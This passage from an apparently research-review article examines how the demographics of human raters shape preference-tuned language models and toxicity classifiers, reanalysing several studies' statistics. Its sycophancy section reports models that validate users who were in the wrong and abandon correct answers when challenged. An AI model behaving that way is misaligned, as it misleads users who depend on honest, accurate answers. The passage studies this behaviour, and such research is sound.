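Here $y_{ij}$ is person $i$'s rating of item $j$, $k$ is "disagree" or "neutral", and $\theta_k$ is the threshold above that category. The person's traits are $z_i$, with weights $\beta$. The term $u_i$ is the person's baseline, and $v_{c(j)}$ is the baseline for the item's context, which appears to be the instruction that produced the answer.

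For toxicity, the weight for men compared with women was −0.197, which gives an odds ratio of $e^{-0.197}$, or 0.82. This means that men's odds of agreeing that an answer was toxic were 18% lower than women's, though Ali and colleagues write that men rated the answers "18% less toxic". If women agree 40% of the time, their odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67. Multiplying by 0.82 gives men odds of 0.55, so they agree 35% of the time, a gap of less than five percentage points. If women agreed only 10% of the time, men would agree 8.4% of the time.

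The table shows all the differences that were significant at the 5% level. The last column assumes that 40% of the comparison group agrees.

| Raters | Compared with | Quality | Odds ratio | Share agreeing, if 40% of the comparison group agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | Women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 35% |
| Men | Women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 35% |
| Conservatives | Liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 46% |
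| Conservatives | Liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 46% |
| Black raters | White raters | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 49% |
| Black raters | White raters | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 51% |
| Ages 51–60 | Ages 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 28% |

The paper's abstract reports that conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness were 27.9% higher, but 27.9% is the figure for sensitivity. The figure for emotional awareness is 27.1%, and it refers to odds rather than to the ratings themselves.

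These seven results come from 70 coefficients, of which three or four would be significant by chance. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction across all 70, the gender difference in toxicity and the ethnic difference in emotional awareness remain significant, but the political difference does not. Ali and colleagues chose which groups to compare in training partly by which differences were significant, and differences selected this way tend to be larger in the sample than in the population.

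Country had no significant effect on any of the five qualities, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest one. For toxicity, the 95% interval for the odds ratio comparing Germans with Americans is about 0.80 to 1.07, which includes a difference as large as the one between men and women.

### Differences between the trained models

For each comparison, Ali and colleagues took equal numbers of ratings from the two groups and used DPO to tune a separate copy of a model on each group's ratings. They did this with seven open models of 1 to 14 billion parameters, all altered to refuse less. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored each tuned model's answers for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and for emotional awareness, as either 0 or 1. The researchers averaged the seven results, giving more weight to the more precise ones.

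Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's (p = 0.002). Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' (p = 0.010), and models trained on White raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than models trained on Black raters' (p = 0.001). GPT-4o-mini gave each answer a yes or no for emotional awareness, so a difference of 0.049 means it judged about five more answers in every hundred to be emotionally aware.

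The next table compares these differences with the effects of other changes in the same study.

| Change | Effect on toxicity | Effect on emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | −0.035 | Not significant |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Not significant | +0.049 |
| White raters' ratings instead of Black raters' | Not significant | +0.046 |
| Five-point ratings instead of binary ones | −0.044 | Not reported |
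| All ratings instead of a majority vote | −0.084 | Not reported |
| Training on everyone's ratings instead of no training | −0.242 | +0.083 |

The gender difference is about a seventh as large as the overall effect of training. The differences by politics and ethnicity are more than half as large as training's effect on emotional awareness, which was small. These proportions are rough because the models trained on everyone had more data than the group-trained models. The starting models also had unusually few safeguards, which left a lot of toxicity to remove. A commercial chatbot would have less room for improvement, so swapping raters could have a smaller absolute effect.

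Ali and colleagues conclude that each group influences only the quality it rated, because they found no significant effect on the other quality. For gender, the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence. Training on everyone's toxicity ratings also raised emotional awareness by 0.068, nearly as much as training on emotional awareness ratings did. If the gender difference carried over in the same proportion, it would change emotional awareness by only about 0.01, which could easily go undetected in this experiment.

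The models also answered 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Averaged over the seven models, the liberal-trained versions scored 0.1 points lower than the conservative-trained ones, the White-trained 0.2 points lower than the Black-trained, and the female-trained 0.8 points higher than the male-trained. So there is no sign that one group's ratings damaged the models' general ability. But two of the seven models scored about 24% before any tuning, roughly the score expected from guessing on a four-option test, so their results may be weak evidence about more capable systems.

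### Why more generous raters produced lower scores

Conservative and Black raters were more likely than liberal and White raters to call an answer emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. Ali and colleagues link the Black raters' higher ratings to research suggesting that Black Americans attend more closely to emotional nuance. If closer attention explained the higher ratings, one might expect those ratings to produce a more emotionally aware model.

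Generosity alone shouldn't affect the outcome, because it cancels out in comparisons between answers to the same prompt. Something else must have lowered the models' scores, and how the researchers formed the pairs may have contributed.

The paper's supplement defines the chosen answer as the one that participants rated higher, but doesn't state whether the same person rated both answers. Nearly all the training pairs must have combined different people's ratings, unless the researchers paired answers to different prompts. If the common set contained five answers to each prompt, one for each of four instructions and one without an instruction, any two of a person's five random items had a 4 in 1,760 chance of sharing a prompt. Five items form ten possible pairs, so across 1,095 people, only about 25 pairs would be expected to share a prompt.

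When ratings from different people are combined, differences in their personal standards can change which answer scores higher. Suppose two raters both think answer A is one point better than answer B, but one of them rates everything two points higher. If the generous rater scores only B and the strict one scores only A, B scores one point higher. Within a group, such errors go in both directions and mostly add noise. A group whose members differ more in generosity would produce noisier pairs and probably a weaker training effect.

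The supplement also refers to individual "accept/reject" judgments, which might mean that the researchers sorted answers by whether a rater agreed that they were emotionally aware. If so, more generous groups would have put more mediocre answers on the accepted side. This would fit all three comparisons, because the stricter group's model got the better score in each. Women were stricter about toxicity, and liberal and White raters were stricter about emotional awareness. The training files would show whether the researchers formed the pairs this way.

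Conservative raters may also have preferred different answers. Some of the candidates imitated a Republican voter, and conservatives might have found these more considerate than liberals did. A model trained on their ratings would then move toward that style. This would be a real rater-pool effect, and the lower score would reflect a different view of what emotional awareness looks like. The regression can't detect this because it has a single weight per trait. Adding a term for each combination of politics and instruction would test the idea on the existing data.

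Conservative and Black raters may also have been less consistent, or have put so many answers in the top categories that fewer pairs had a clear winner. Ali and colleagues report agreement within each group only for toxicity, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Conservatives agreed with one another less than liberals did (0.33 versus 0.39), but Black raters agreed more than White raters did (0.44 versus 0.35). The ethnic difference therefore counts against this explanation, though the figure for Black raters is based on only about 100 items that two or more of them judged.

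The toxicity results also count against the idea that conservative and Black raters' data was generally weaker for training. Training on everyone's ratings of emotional awareness lowered toxicity by about 0.146. If conservative or Black raters' data had simply produced a smaller improvement of the same kind, their models should have been roughly 0.08 more toxic than the liberal-trained and White-trained ones. The researchers found no significant difference, and they would probably have noticed one of 0.08, since they could detect a difference of 0.035 between the gender groups.

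Finally, GPT-4o-mini's scores for emotional awareness may be closer to those that liberal and White raters would give. Ali and colleagues checked its scores against two human experts on 50 answers and found 85% agreement. With so few answers, the margin of error is about ten points. They don't report agreement separately for each group's models, or whether conservative and Black participants would have agreed with the scores. A slightly higher error rate on one model's style could by itself produce a five-point difference.

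Ali and colleagues attribute the results to fundamental differences in how the groups evaluate harm and emotional quality, but their measurements don't separate such differences from the effects of pair formation, noise or the judge. If conservative and liberal raters, and Black and White raters, judged both models' answers without knowing which was which, their choices would at least show whether each group prefers the model trained on its own ratings.

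### Whether other raters would give the same result

Training seven models makes it less likely that the results depend on one random seed or one base model. But all seven used ratings from the same participants, so if the White participants in the sample had unusual tastes, every model would have learned from them.

The reported p-values leave out the error from who happened to take part. One can calculate how large the standard deviation of that error, $r$, would have to be to change the conclusions. Each p-value implies a standard error, and accounting for $r$ as well widens the 95% interval. A conclusion changes once $r$ is large enough for the interval to include zero.

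| Comparison | Difference | Standard error implied by the p-value | Standard deviation of $r$ at which significance is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women and men, toxicity | −0.035 | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| Liberals and conservatives, emotional awareness | +0.049 | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| White and Black raters, emotional awareness | +0.046 | 0.014 | 0.019 |

These thresholds are low. Only 138 participants were Black, so the ethnic comparison used at most 690 ratings per group. If two random groups of 138 people came from the same population, and the correlation between one person's ratings was 0.1, the shares of ratings agreeing that an answer is emotionally aware would typically differ by about 0.03 by chance. Training might shrink or enlarge that difference, so the actual size of $r$ is unknown. The political comparison is similarly limited, because the 208 conservative participants gave at most 1,040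 ratings. The gender comparison had the most people, with 549 women and 510 men, but also the smallest effect.

Ali and colleagues could estimate $r$ without recruiting more participants. They could draw two random groups of 138 from their 748 White participants, train models on each group, and measure the difference in emotional awareness. Repeating this would provide the random-split control that the study lacks. If the differences were often around 0.046, the result for ethnicity would be unremarkable.

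The common set also did not give the groups identical training data. With 690 ratings each, the Black and White groups would each have covered roughly 600 of the 1,761 items, with fewer than 200 in common. Random assignment should have prevented systematic differences between the groups' items, but the prompts and answers could still differ somewhat by chance, adding another source of random variation. Each group probably had few usable pairs. Even if the set contained five answers to every prompt, 690 ratings would give only about 540 comparisons between answers to the same prompt, before discarding ties.

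The ethnic groups may also have differed in where their members lived. Nearly half the participants lived in Germany, and most of the Black participants probably lived in the US. If so, the White group contained many more Germans than the Black group, and the Germans read translated items. The regression on ratings adjusts for country, but equalizing the number of ratings per ethnic group does not. Matching within countries, or using only Americans, would remove this confound. Neither the main text nor the supplement reports how many participants of each ethnicity lived in each country, or whether the models trained on the German text that German participants read.

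### Rating scales and ways of combining ratings

Ali and colleagues also varied how they prepared the toxicity ratings, using raters from all groups. They found that finer scales and keeping every rating reduced toxicity most, and they say these technical choices had stronger effects than the raters' demographics. But unlike the demographic comparisons, these didn't keep the amount of data constant.

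Ali and colleagues converted the original five-point ratings to three-point and binary scales. The five-point version reduced toxicity by 0.242, the three-point version by 0.225 and the binary version by 0.198. For the binary version, the researchers dropped every "neutral" rating and merged "agree" with "strongly agree", so a pair of answers with those two ratings became a tie. Having fewer pairs may explain some of the smaller reduction. The experiment measures the effect of discarding detail after collecting it. People who see only two options from the start might judge differently, and the researchers recommend collecting such ratings directly.

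The five methods of combining ratings differed even more in how much data they left:

| Method | What remains for each item | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | About three ratings | 0.242 |
| Average | One rating, rounded to the nearest category | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | 0.158 |
| Random selection | One person's rating | 0.146 |
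| Full consensus | A rating only if everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Raters disagreed on about 85% of the 1,761 items, so the consensus method kept only about 260. Its poor result could come entirely from the loss of data. The researchers could have tested this by training another model on 260 random items.

A majority vote keeps every item, but with about three raters and five options there is often no majority. If three raters choose "strongly disagree", "disagree" and "strongly agree", the method picks one of those answers at random. This may be why majority voting did little better than random selection.

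Keeping all ratings worked better than taking a majority vote, which Ali and colleagues interpret as evidence that disagreement carries a useful signal and that majority voting suppresses minority perspectives. But averaging performed almost as well as keeping every rating, even though it also leaves one rating per item and hides the disagreement. This suggests a simpler explanation, that both methods benefit from using everyone's judgment, which cancels some individual error. The experiment is good evidence for using several raters' judgments of each answer, but it doesn't show that the gain came from minority views.

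The researchers also compared DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method in which a model writes several answers to a prompt and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the average. When they trained for both qualities together, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159 and GRPO by 0.020. The raters had judged only answers by Wizard-Vicuna, and the supplement doesn't explain how the researchers assigned rewards to new answers, so it is hard to tell whether the difference comes from the method or the rewards.

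### Toxicity and safety classifiers

A simpler experiment is to train only a classifier that judges text, without using it to tune a chatbot. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Rosen and colleagues formed three separate pools of US raters: African American people, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. All three pools labelled the same online comments, many of which mentioned these groups, and their labels differed significantly on comments related to identity. The researchers then trained a toxicity model on each pool's labels and compared the models' scores on several test sets.

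In one respect, this design is closer to the definition of a rater-pool effect than that of Ali and colleagues, since each pool labelled the whole set of comments. But the recruitment may have made the pools more alike than the populations they came from. All raters were between 18 and 35 and had answered at least 75% of 50 screening questions correctly. The recruitment company then chose those with the highest accuracy. Goyal and colleagues left ambiguous comments about the two identity groups out of the screening to avoid imposing a correct answer on the cases they were studying, but the screening could still have removed people with an unusual idea of toxicity in general.

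Goyal and colleagues also describe earlier work that trained toxicity classifiers on labels from raters of different genders, first languages, ages and education levels, and found significant differences in the classifiers' accuracy. Such differences depend on whose labels count as correct in the test, so a classifier trained on older raters' labels may look inaccurate only because younger people labelled the test comments.

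Experiments that train a separate model on each group's ratings of shared items appear to be rare, and no well-known one uses DICES. The closest is *Beyond Demographics*, which used DICES-350 but gave a single model the raters' traits as inputs. DICES-350 is well suited to such an experiment, since its shared items would let a researcher train one safety classifier per group on the same text.

Let $s_j^g$ be the share of group $g$ that called conversation $j$ unsafe, leaving out the 6% of ratings that were "unsure", and let $f_\phi(x_j)$ be the classifier's predicted probability. Training would minimise

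$$\mathcal{L}_g(\phi) = -\sum_{j}\Big[s_j^g \log f_\phi(x_j) + (1-s_j^g)\log\big(1-f_\phi(x_j)\big)\Big],$$

which is lowest when the prediction for each conversation equals the group's share. For the conversation about the lynching tree, the ideal prediction would be about 70% after training on Black raters and 36% after training on White raters. A filter that blocks replies above 50% would block this one in the first case and allow it in the second.

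A group's overall strictness matters much more in a safety filter than in preference training, where it cancels out. If one group is slightly more likely to call any conversation unsafe, a classifier trained on its ratings will block more replies. The choice of raters could therefore affect a safety filter more than a chatbot tuned with the same classifier as its reward model.

The 350 conversations are a small training set, and the researcher would have to set some aside for testing. The small number of raters is a more serious limit. If the correlation between one person's ratings is 0.1, the 8,050 ratings from 23 Black raters carry as much information as about 224 independent ones. Since about a third of all ratings were "unsafe", a comparison with the 25 White raters would reliably detect only differences of about 12 percentage points or more in the overall rate of "unsafe" ratings. Homan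 and colleagues found that combinations of ethnicity and gender mattered more than either trait alone, but splitting the raters by both would leave about ten people in a typical group.

Good controls take little compute on DICES because small classifiers train quickly on its 350 conversations. A researcher could shuffle the raters' group labels and retrain hundreds of times. The researcher could also train one classifier on the judgments of half the Black raters and another on those of an equal number of White raters, then check which better predicts the remaining Black raters' judgments of conversations that neither classifier had seen. Training a classifier on each safety question in DICES would show whether groups differ more on some kinds of harm than on others, although testing many questions would require correcting for multiple comparisons.

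A newer dataset has a better balance of people and items, but it concerns images. *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024) recruited 23 people for each of 30 combinations of gender, age group and ethnicity. Every combination covered the same 1,000 pairs of prompts and generated images, with each person rating 50. Before unreliable raters were removed, each of the five ethnic groups had 138 people, the same as the number of Black participants in the study by Ali and colleagues, but each group gave 6,900 ratings instead of 690. At a correlation of 0.1, comparing two such groups would reliably detect a difference of about six percentage points. Because each ethnic group had the same mix of ages and genders, those traits could not explain a difference between classifiers trained on two ethnic groups' ratings.

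## Experiments that turn survey answers into group preferences

Ali and colleagues had ratings from only 138 Black participants. Each OpinionQA poll has at least 2,500 respondents, so a group's answers depend much less on who happened to take part. But the respondents never judged a chatbot's replies, so researchers have to construct preference pairs from their survey answers.

### Training on the answer options

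Early methods used the poll's own options as the candidate answers. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) tried to predict a group's opinions from a few examples. Their data covered 22 US groups, with 500 OpinionQA questions on which groups often disagree, and 14 countries from GlobalOpinionQA. Each option's score was the share of the group that chose it, so an option with 30% support scored 0.3 even if another option was more popular.

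They attached a small extra network to a language model and trained it to fill in missing scores. Let $x_i$ be the language model's numerical representation of a question with one of its options, and $y_i$ the group's score for that option. The network sees the first $m$ scores and learns to maximise

$$\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_{1:n},\, y_{1:m}),$$

which is the log-probability it assigns to the remaining scores. After practising on 40% to 80% of the groups, it predicted the answers of groups it had never seen from 15 or 20 examples. It matched real opinion 7.1% better than the next-best method for the US groups and 8.4% better for the countries.

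The network learns mostly from other groups, so its success doesn't show how one group's data would affect a model. Zhao, Dang and Grover also trained a separate reward model on each group's examples, which is closer to the experiments discussed so far. These reward models matched their groups less well than language models tuned separately on the same examples, perhaps because they overfitted. With so few examples, the result is weak evidence of how the two approaches would compare on a full dataset. Giving the extra network a description of the group made its predictions slightly worse, so it was relying on the group's answers.

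Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, worked on a different problem. When one model learns from several groups, ordinary training minimises the average loss, and a small or unusual group can end up badly served. Their method minimises the loss of whichever group is worst off:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \max_{g}\; \mathcal{L}(\pi, D_g).$$

The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's losses are high. Ramesh and colleagues abbreviate the method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to Group Relative Policy Optimization, the reinforcement-learning method that Ali and colleagues tried.

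They tested it on GlobalOpinionQA with the small model Gemma-2B, using answers from people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They treated each country's most popular option as the chosen answer and a random other option as the rejected one. Averaged over five seeds, the worst-served country had a lower loss and higher accuracy than with the standard version of the same training, and the countries' losses were closer together.

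Lack of data doesn't seem to explain why results were poor for some countries. If the paper numbers the countries in the order it lists them, the two with the worst results were Egypt, with 570 questions, and Japan, with 712, the most of any country. China had only 309. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the two poor results to the base model, which already handled those countries' answers poorly.

Every prompt in this experiment began with "Opinion of people in" and the country's name. A model could therefore succeed by learning what Nigerians think, without becoming more likely to express those views to a user who hadn't mentioned Nigeria.

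### From a poll question to a chat reply

Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, turned OpinionQA into conversations that never name the group. They based the rewriting on *No Preference Left Behind* (2024), which concerns training on the range of beliefs within a group. Suppose a poll asks whether the US should admit more legal immigrants, fewer, or about the same number. The procedure then has five steps:

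1. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, rewrites the question as a message that a user might send, such as "I keep seeing arguments about legal immigration. Where do you come down on the numbers?" The message gives no opinion and doesn't mention the options. Each training question gets three versions.
2. For every version and every option, the same language model writes three replies of two to five sentences. Each reply argues for its option without hedging.
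3. An LLM judge labels each reply as a stance, a refusal or a hedge, and the researchers keep only the stances. They drop any question that loses an option entirely, which reduced 1,506 questions to 1,330.
4. The poll supplies the preference. If "fewer" is the most common answer among Republicans, a reply arguing for "fewer" becomes the chosen answer in the Republican data, and a reply arguing for either of the other options becomes the rejected one.
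5. The researchers remove questions that 30 or fewer of the group's respondents answered, and questions on which every group under comparison has the same most common answer.

The experiments used datasets for 13 groups, divided by politics, gender, education, income or marital status. The political datasets count independents who lean toward a party as members of it and exclude people who lean toward neither party. Within each trait, the groups' datasets had the same questions and the same number of pairs, 30 per question. Democrats and Republicans had 28,170 pairs each, and women and men had 13,500 each.

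Those totals overstate how much information the data contain about a group. The 28,170 Democratic pairs come from 939 training questions, and each question contributes just one fact, the Democrats' most common answer.

The number of distinct questions may be smaller still. The researchers had 1,065 questions available for training, so 939 distinct questions would mean that Democrats and Republicans have different top answers on 88% of those available. The equivalent figure for women and men would be 42%, which seems far too high. At those rates, the 265 test questions would produce about 550 comparisons per trait between groups with different top answers, but the paper reports about 171.

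The numbers fit much better if the training lists count the rewritten versions, three per question, which would predict about 180 comparisons. Step five would then have removed most of the poll, since Democrats and Republicans would differ on about 29% of questions, and women and men on about 14%.

### How far the models moved toward their groups

The researchers adapted four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters to each group in three ways. The first was a prompt that named the user's trait, such as political leaning. The second was supervised tuning, which trains the model to reproduce the chosen replies without using the rejected ones. The third was direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on both the chosen and the rejected replies.

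To test a model, the researchers gave it a rewritten question from the 265 they had set aside. Without having the model write a reply, they calculated the probability it assigned to the prewritten replies for each option, adjusting for length. They counted the option with the most probable replies as the model's choice.

The table covers only questions on which two groups have different top answers, and averages the results over the four models and five traits. The last two columns give the gap between how often the model chooses its own group's answer and how often it chooses the other group's.

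| Version | Chose own group's answer | Chose the other group's answer | Chose neither | Gap, politics | Gap, marital status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 29.1% | 29.1% | 41.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Prompt | 30.2% | 28.2% | 41.6% | 6.2 points | 0 |
| Supervised tuning | 37.7% | 30.3% | 32.0% | 14.6 | 5.8 |
| DPO | 40.6% | 28.0% | 31.4% | 26.8 | 7.2 |

DPO clearly moved the models toward their own groups, even on questions they had not trained on. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues point out that a general improvement at guessing popular answers would have raised both groups' rates, but the other group's rate fell slightly. Some of the own-group gain could still come from a general improvement, because the DPO models were about ten points less likely than the untuned ones to choose an option that neither group favored. If that shift had benefited both groups equally, it would have raised each rate by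 about five points, and the remaining six points or so of the own-group gain would be specific to the group.

The next table shows how often the models' choice matched the group's top answer on all the test questions, averaged over the four models.

| Group | Pairs | Before training | After DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 28,170 | 40.5% | 53.4% | 12.9 points |
| Republicans | 28,170 | 34.9% | 41.7% | 6.8 |
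| Women | 13,500 | 39.0% | 48.2% | 9.2 |
| Men | 13,500 | 40.8% | 43.6% | 2.8 |
| High school or less | 22,740 | 39.1% | 45.5% | 6.4 |
| Some college | 22,740 | 41.2% | 48.4% | 7.3 |
| College graduates | 22,740 | 40.1% | 47.8% | 7.7 |
| Low income | 19,440 | 40.5% | 49.4% | 8.9 |
| Middle income | 19,440 | 40.6% | 47.4% | 6.8 |
| High income | 19,440 | 39.8% | 46.2% | 6.5 |
| Married or partnered | 19,350 | 40.0% | 44.9% | 4.9 |
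| Previously married | 19,350 | 40.0% | 46.4% | 6.4 |
| Never married | 19,350 | 40.3% | 49.1% | 8.8 |

Some groups gained more than others from the same amount of data. Democrats' and Republicans' gains differed by 6.1 points (95% interval 1.3 to 11.4), and women's and men's differed by 6.3 (2.5 to 9.9). Never-married people gained 3.6 points more than married or partnered people, but the lower end of the interval is 0.1. The intervals for differences by education and income include zero.

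These gains are a poor measure of how much a group's own opinions affected the model. The women's models gained 9.2 points, or about 24 of the 265 questions. If women's and men's top answers differ on only 14% of questions, they differ on about 37 in the test. For the whole gain to come from those 37, the women's models would have had to get 24 more of them right. More likely, they also improved on questions where women and men agree, and improved more than the men's models did. Scoring the men's models on women's answers would separate the effect of women's opinions from this general improvement, as in the better test of the Stanford country models.

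Zhao, Xiao and colleagues suggest several other reasons for the unequal gains but don't test any of them. Tuned models already lean left in US politics, so moving them further left may be easier. Members of some groups may also agree with each other more, or hold views closer to those the model started with.

Chance in training could also explain the differences, because the researchers trained each model with only one seed. If the standard deviation between seeds were two points, which is within the range Liu and colleagues found on a similar measure, seed variation alone would give a gap averaged over four models a margin of error of about 2.8 points. With the uncertainty from the choice of test questions added, the gender difference would still be clear, the political difference would be barely significant, and the marital difference would no longer be significant.

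Step five would leave a random-split control with hardly any questions to train on, because two random halves of a large poll would almost always have the same top answers. Keeping the political questions anyway would give both halves nearly identical labels. Training two models on those labels, with different seeds and different draws of the written replies, would show how much models differ for reasons unrelated to the group. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues suggest building datasets for random groups of respondents.

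### Changes in sycophancy

The study's main purpose was to test whether training on a group's opinions also changes sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. The test prompts didn't name any group.

In the social sycophancy test, the models replied to 200 posts per trait from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers had judged every author to be in the wrong. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, rated the replies from 1 to 5 for validation (how strongly they affirmed the author), indirectness, and acceptance of the author's framing. In the factual sycophancy test, the user either hinted at an answer before the model responded or challenged the model's answer by saying, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"

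The table compares the DPO models for the two parties, with results averaged over the four base models. The p-value is from a test for differences among all 13 groups, after removing differences between the five traits.

| Measure | Trained on Democrats | Trained on Republicans | p-value, all groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, 1 to 5 | 2.93 | 2.66 | 0.015 |
| Correct answers that became wrong after a challenge | 10.1% | 13.1% | 0.001 |
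| Accuracy gained after a challenge | 7.9 points | 3.7 points | 0.010 |
| Accuracy lost to misleading hints | 4.3 points | 5.7 points | 0.22 |
| Average change in accuracy over all hints | 4.2 points | 2.5 points | 0.30 |
| Indirectness, 1 to 5 | 3.23 | 3.32 | 0.17 |
| Acceptance of the author's framing, 1 to 5 | 4.39 | 4.41 | 0.93 |

The first three measures would remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction for seven tests. Relative to the untuned models, training on Republican answers lowered validation in all four base models, and training on Democratic answers raised it in three. The Democrat-trained models also gave up fewer correct answers under pressure than the untuned models in every case. Training on Republican answers did not produce this improvement.

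The p-values come from shuffling the group labels among the finished models, which detects shifts that recur across base models. But for each group, all four base models were trained on the same pairs. A quirk in the replies GPT-OSS-120B wrote could therefore recur in all four and look like an effect of the group.

The difference in validation may reflect opinions about work and family that the models absorbed, rather than greater sycophancy, as Zhao, Xiao and colleagues acknowledge. For example, one man described leaving work for five hours to see his 92-year-old grandmother in hospital, then cutting short his lunch break after his supervisor complained. A Democrat-trained model told him he was not the bad guy and suggested that his employer might have staffing problems. The Republican-trained model stressed workplace rules.

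The most similar training question they found for that post asked whether respondents had reduced their work hours to balance work and family. The most common answer was "Yes, I have" among Democrats and "No, I have not" among Republicans. The conversion is flawed here because it turned answers about people's lives into views for a chatbot to defend.

A one-line prompt telling the model that its user was a Democrat or a Republican produced a 0.26-point difference in validation, nearly the same as the 0.27 points from training on thousands of pairs. The prompt's effect may come from the model's predictions of what such users want to hear.

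Supervised tuning had a much larger effect on style, and the effect depended little on which group's answers a model had trained on. It lowered indirectness by more than a point in all 52 models. The likely cause is the instruction to write replies without hedging, since a model that learns to copy unhedged replies becomes blunter. In DPO, the chosen and rejected replies are both unhedged, so comparing them does little to make the model more or less direct. The average indirectness score across all the models was 1.9 after supervised tuning and 3.3 after DPO.

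DPO also improved the match with the group more than supervised tuning did in 83% of the 52 pairings of group and base model. Comparing group-trained models with an untuned one therefore requires separating the effects of the group's preferences from those of the training method and the written replies.

### Training on text that a group wrote

Another way to give a model a group's outlook is to train it on what members of the group have written. OpinionGPT is a set of versions of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model tuned on posts from Reddit forums where people answer as members of a group, such as r/AskAGerman. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) compared ten of these versions with a Phi-3 model prompted to answer as a member of the same groups. Both answered each of 193 questions from the World Values Survey 500 times.

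On individual questions, OpinionGPT's answers were closer to the group's real distribution than the untuned model's for all ten groups, and closer than the prompted model's for eight of them. The prompted model often gave nearly the same answer every time, while OpinionGPT's answers often varied more than real people's.

Williams and colleagues then tested whether the models reproduced the correlations between opinions found in the survey. For example, if groups that value family highly also tend to respect authority, the models of those groups should show the same pattern. The researchers calculated the correlation between every pair of questions across the ten groups, once for people and once for the models, and measured how well the two sets of correlations matched. OpinionGPT scored 0.09 and prompting scored 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match. Two random halves of the human respondents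 matched each other at 0.999. After the researchers combined the questions into 12 topics, OpinionGPT scored −0.02 and prompting scored 0.24.

A model can therefore come closer to a group's answers on many individual questions and still fail to reproduce how the opinions relate to one another. Williams and colleagues suggest that OpinionGPT did worse because each group has its own separately tuned version, and these versions may diverge. Chance differences between training runs could have the same effect, since each correlation is calculated across only ten groups. The prompted answers all came from one model, which avoids this noise.

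OpinionGPT provides much weaker evidence about raters than the survey-based pairs do. Its training sets for different groups come from Reddit forums that differ in topic and writing style as well as in their users' opinions. Raters normally choose between answers that a language model wrote, so unlike Reddit users, they don't supply the vocabulary or subject matter. Reddit users also tend to be young, which may help explain why the version for older people matched its group less well than most.

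### From poll majorities to raters' choices

Of the survey-based experiments, the one by Zhao, Xiao and colleagues best controls the prompts and the amount of data. Within each trait, the training data for every group has the same questions and the same number of pairs, and one language model writes all the replies. The experiment provides good evidence that preference training can move a model toward a group's opinions. It provides much weaker evidence about the effect of replacing one pool of raters with another, because nobody in any group judged the replies.

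The labels assume that people want a chatbot to argue for their opinions. Someone who wants less immigration might still prefer a reply that sets out both sides, or one that gets the figures right. The LLM judge removed the balanced replies, so a preference for balance couldn't appear in the data.

Labelling by the most common answer also turns small differences between groups into total ones. Suppose 52% of one group and 48% of another prefer "fewer" to "more", and that raters choose between the replies just as they answered the poll. If the two replies were equally likely before tuning, ideal tuning would produce models that favor "fewer" 69% and 31% of the time, even at the strong setting of $\beta = 0.1$. If every label instead follows the group's majority, the recorded shares become 100% and 0%, and nothing in the data stops the two models from moving further apart.

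The result can also be a combination of views that few people hold. If 60% of a group take the majority side on each of three unrelated questions, only 22% take it on all three. A model that always gives the majority answer would fully match the views of only that 22%, and of far fewer people as the number of questions grows.

Removing the questions on which the groups' majorities agree makes the effect even larger. In ordinary preference data, much of what a rater sees is uncontroversial, and Zhang and colleagues found that the candidate answers are often too similar to reveal a disagreement. By contrast, each survey-based pair contains one reply that agrees with the group's majority and one that disagrees with it.

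For these reasons, the 26.8-point political gap probably overstates what would happen if a developer replaced Democratic raters with Republican ones and changed nothing else. But the design could also miss differences that real raters would pass on to a model, because groups may have different tastes in length, tone or humour, which polls about public affairs don't cover.

Researchers could make the estimate more realistic without collecting new data. They could keep the questions on which groups agree and sample labels in proportion to each answer's support, as Zhao, Dang and Grover did when they tuned a separate language model on each group.

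*No Preference Left Behind* describes a way to find out how often ordinary preference pairs involve a disputed opinion. The researchers took 300 random pairs from a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness judgments and had GPT-4o write the conflicting statements that could lie behind each choice. Merging similar statements left 23, such as "Do not promote illegal, harmful, or unethical activities". If Democrats and Republicans mostly agree on statements like these, replacing one group of raters with the other would change few of the labels.

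The most direct check would be to show people from both parties the written replies and ask which they would rather get from a chatbot. If Republicans picked the reply that matches their party's most common answer only 60% of the time, the survey-based labels, which assume 100%, would greatly exaggerate their preference. Adding a balanced reply as a third choice would show how many people want the chatbot to take a side.

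## Experiments that change the mix of raters

Developers seldom train a chatbot on one group's judgments alone. More often they change who enters a mixed pool, for example by recruiting in another country, using a different screening test or collecting judgments from users. These changes alter each group's share of the pool but usually don't remove any group completely. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes Anthropic's raters as mostly White crowdworkers and gives an example of ChatGPT asking a user to choose between two answers, presumably to gather training data.

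If group A supplies a share $\eta$ of the judgments and group B supplies the rest, the share of the pool that prefers a given answer is

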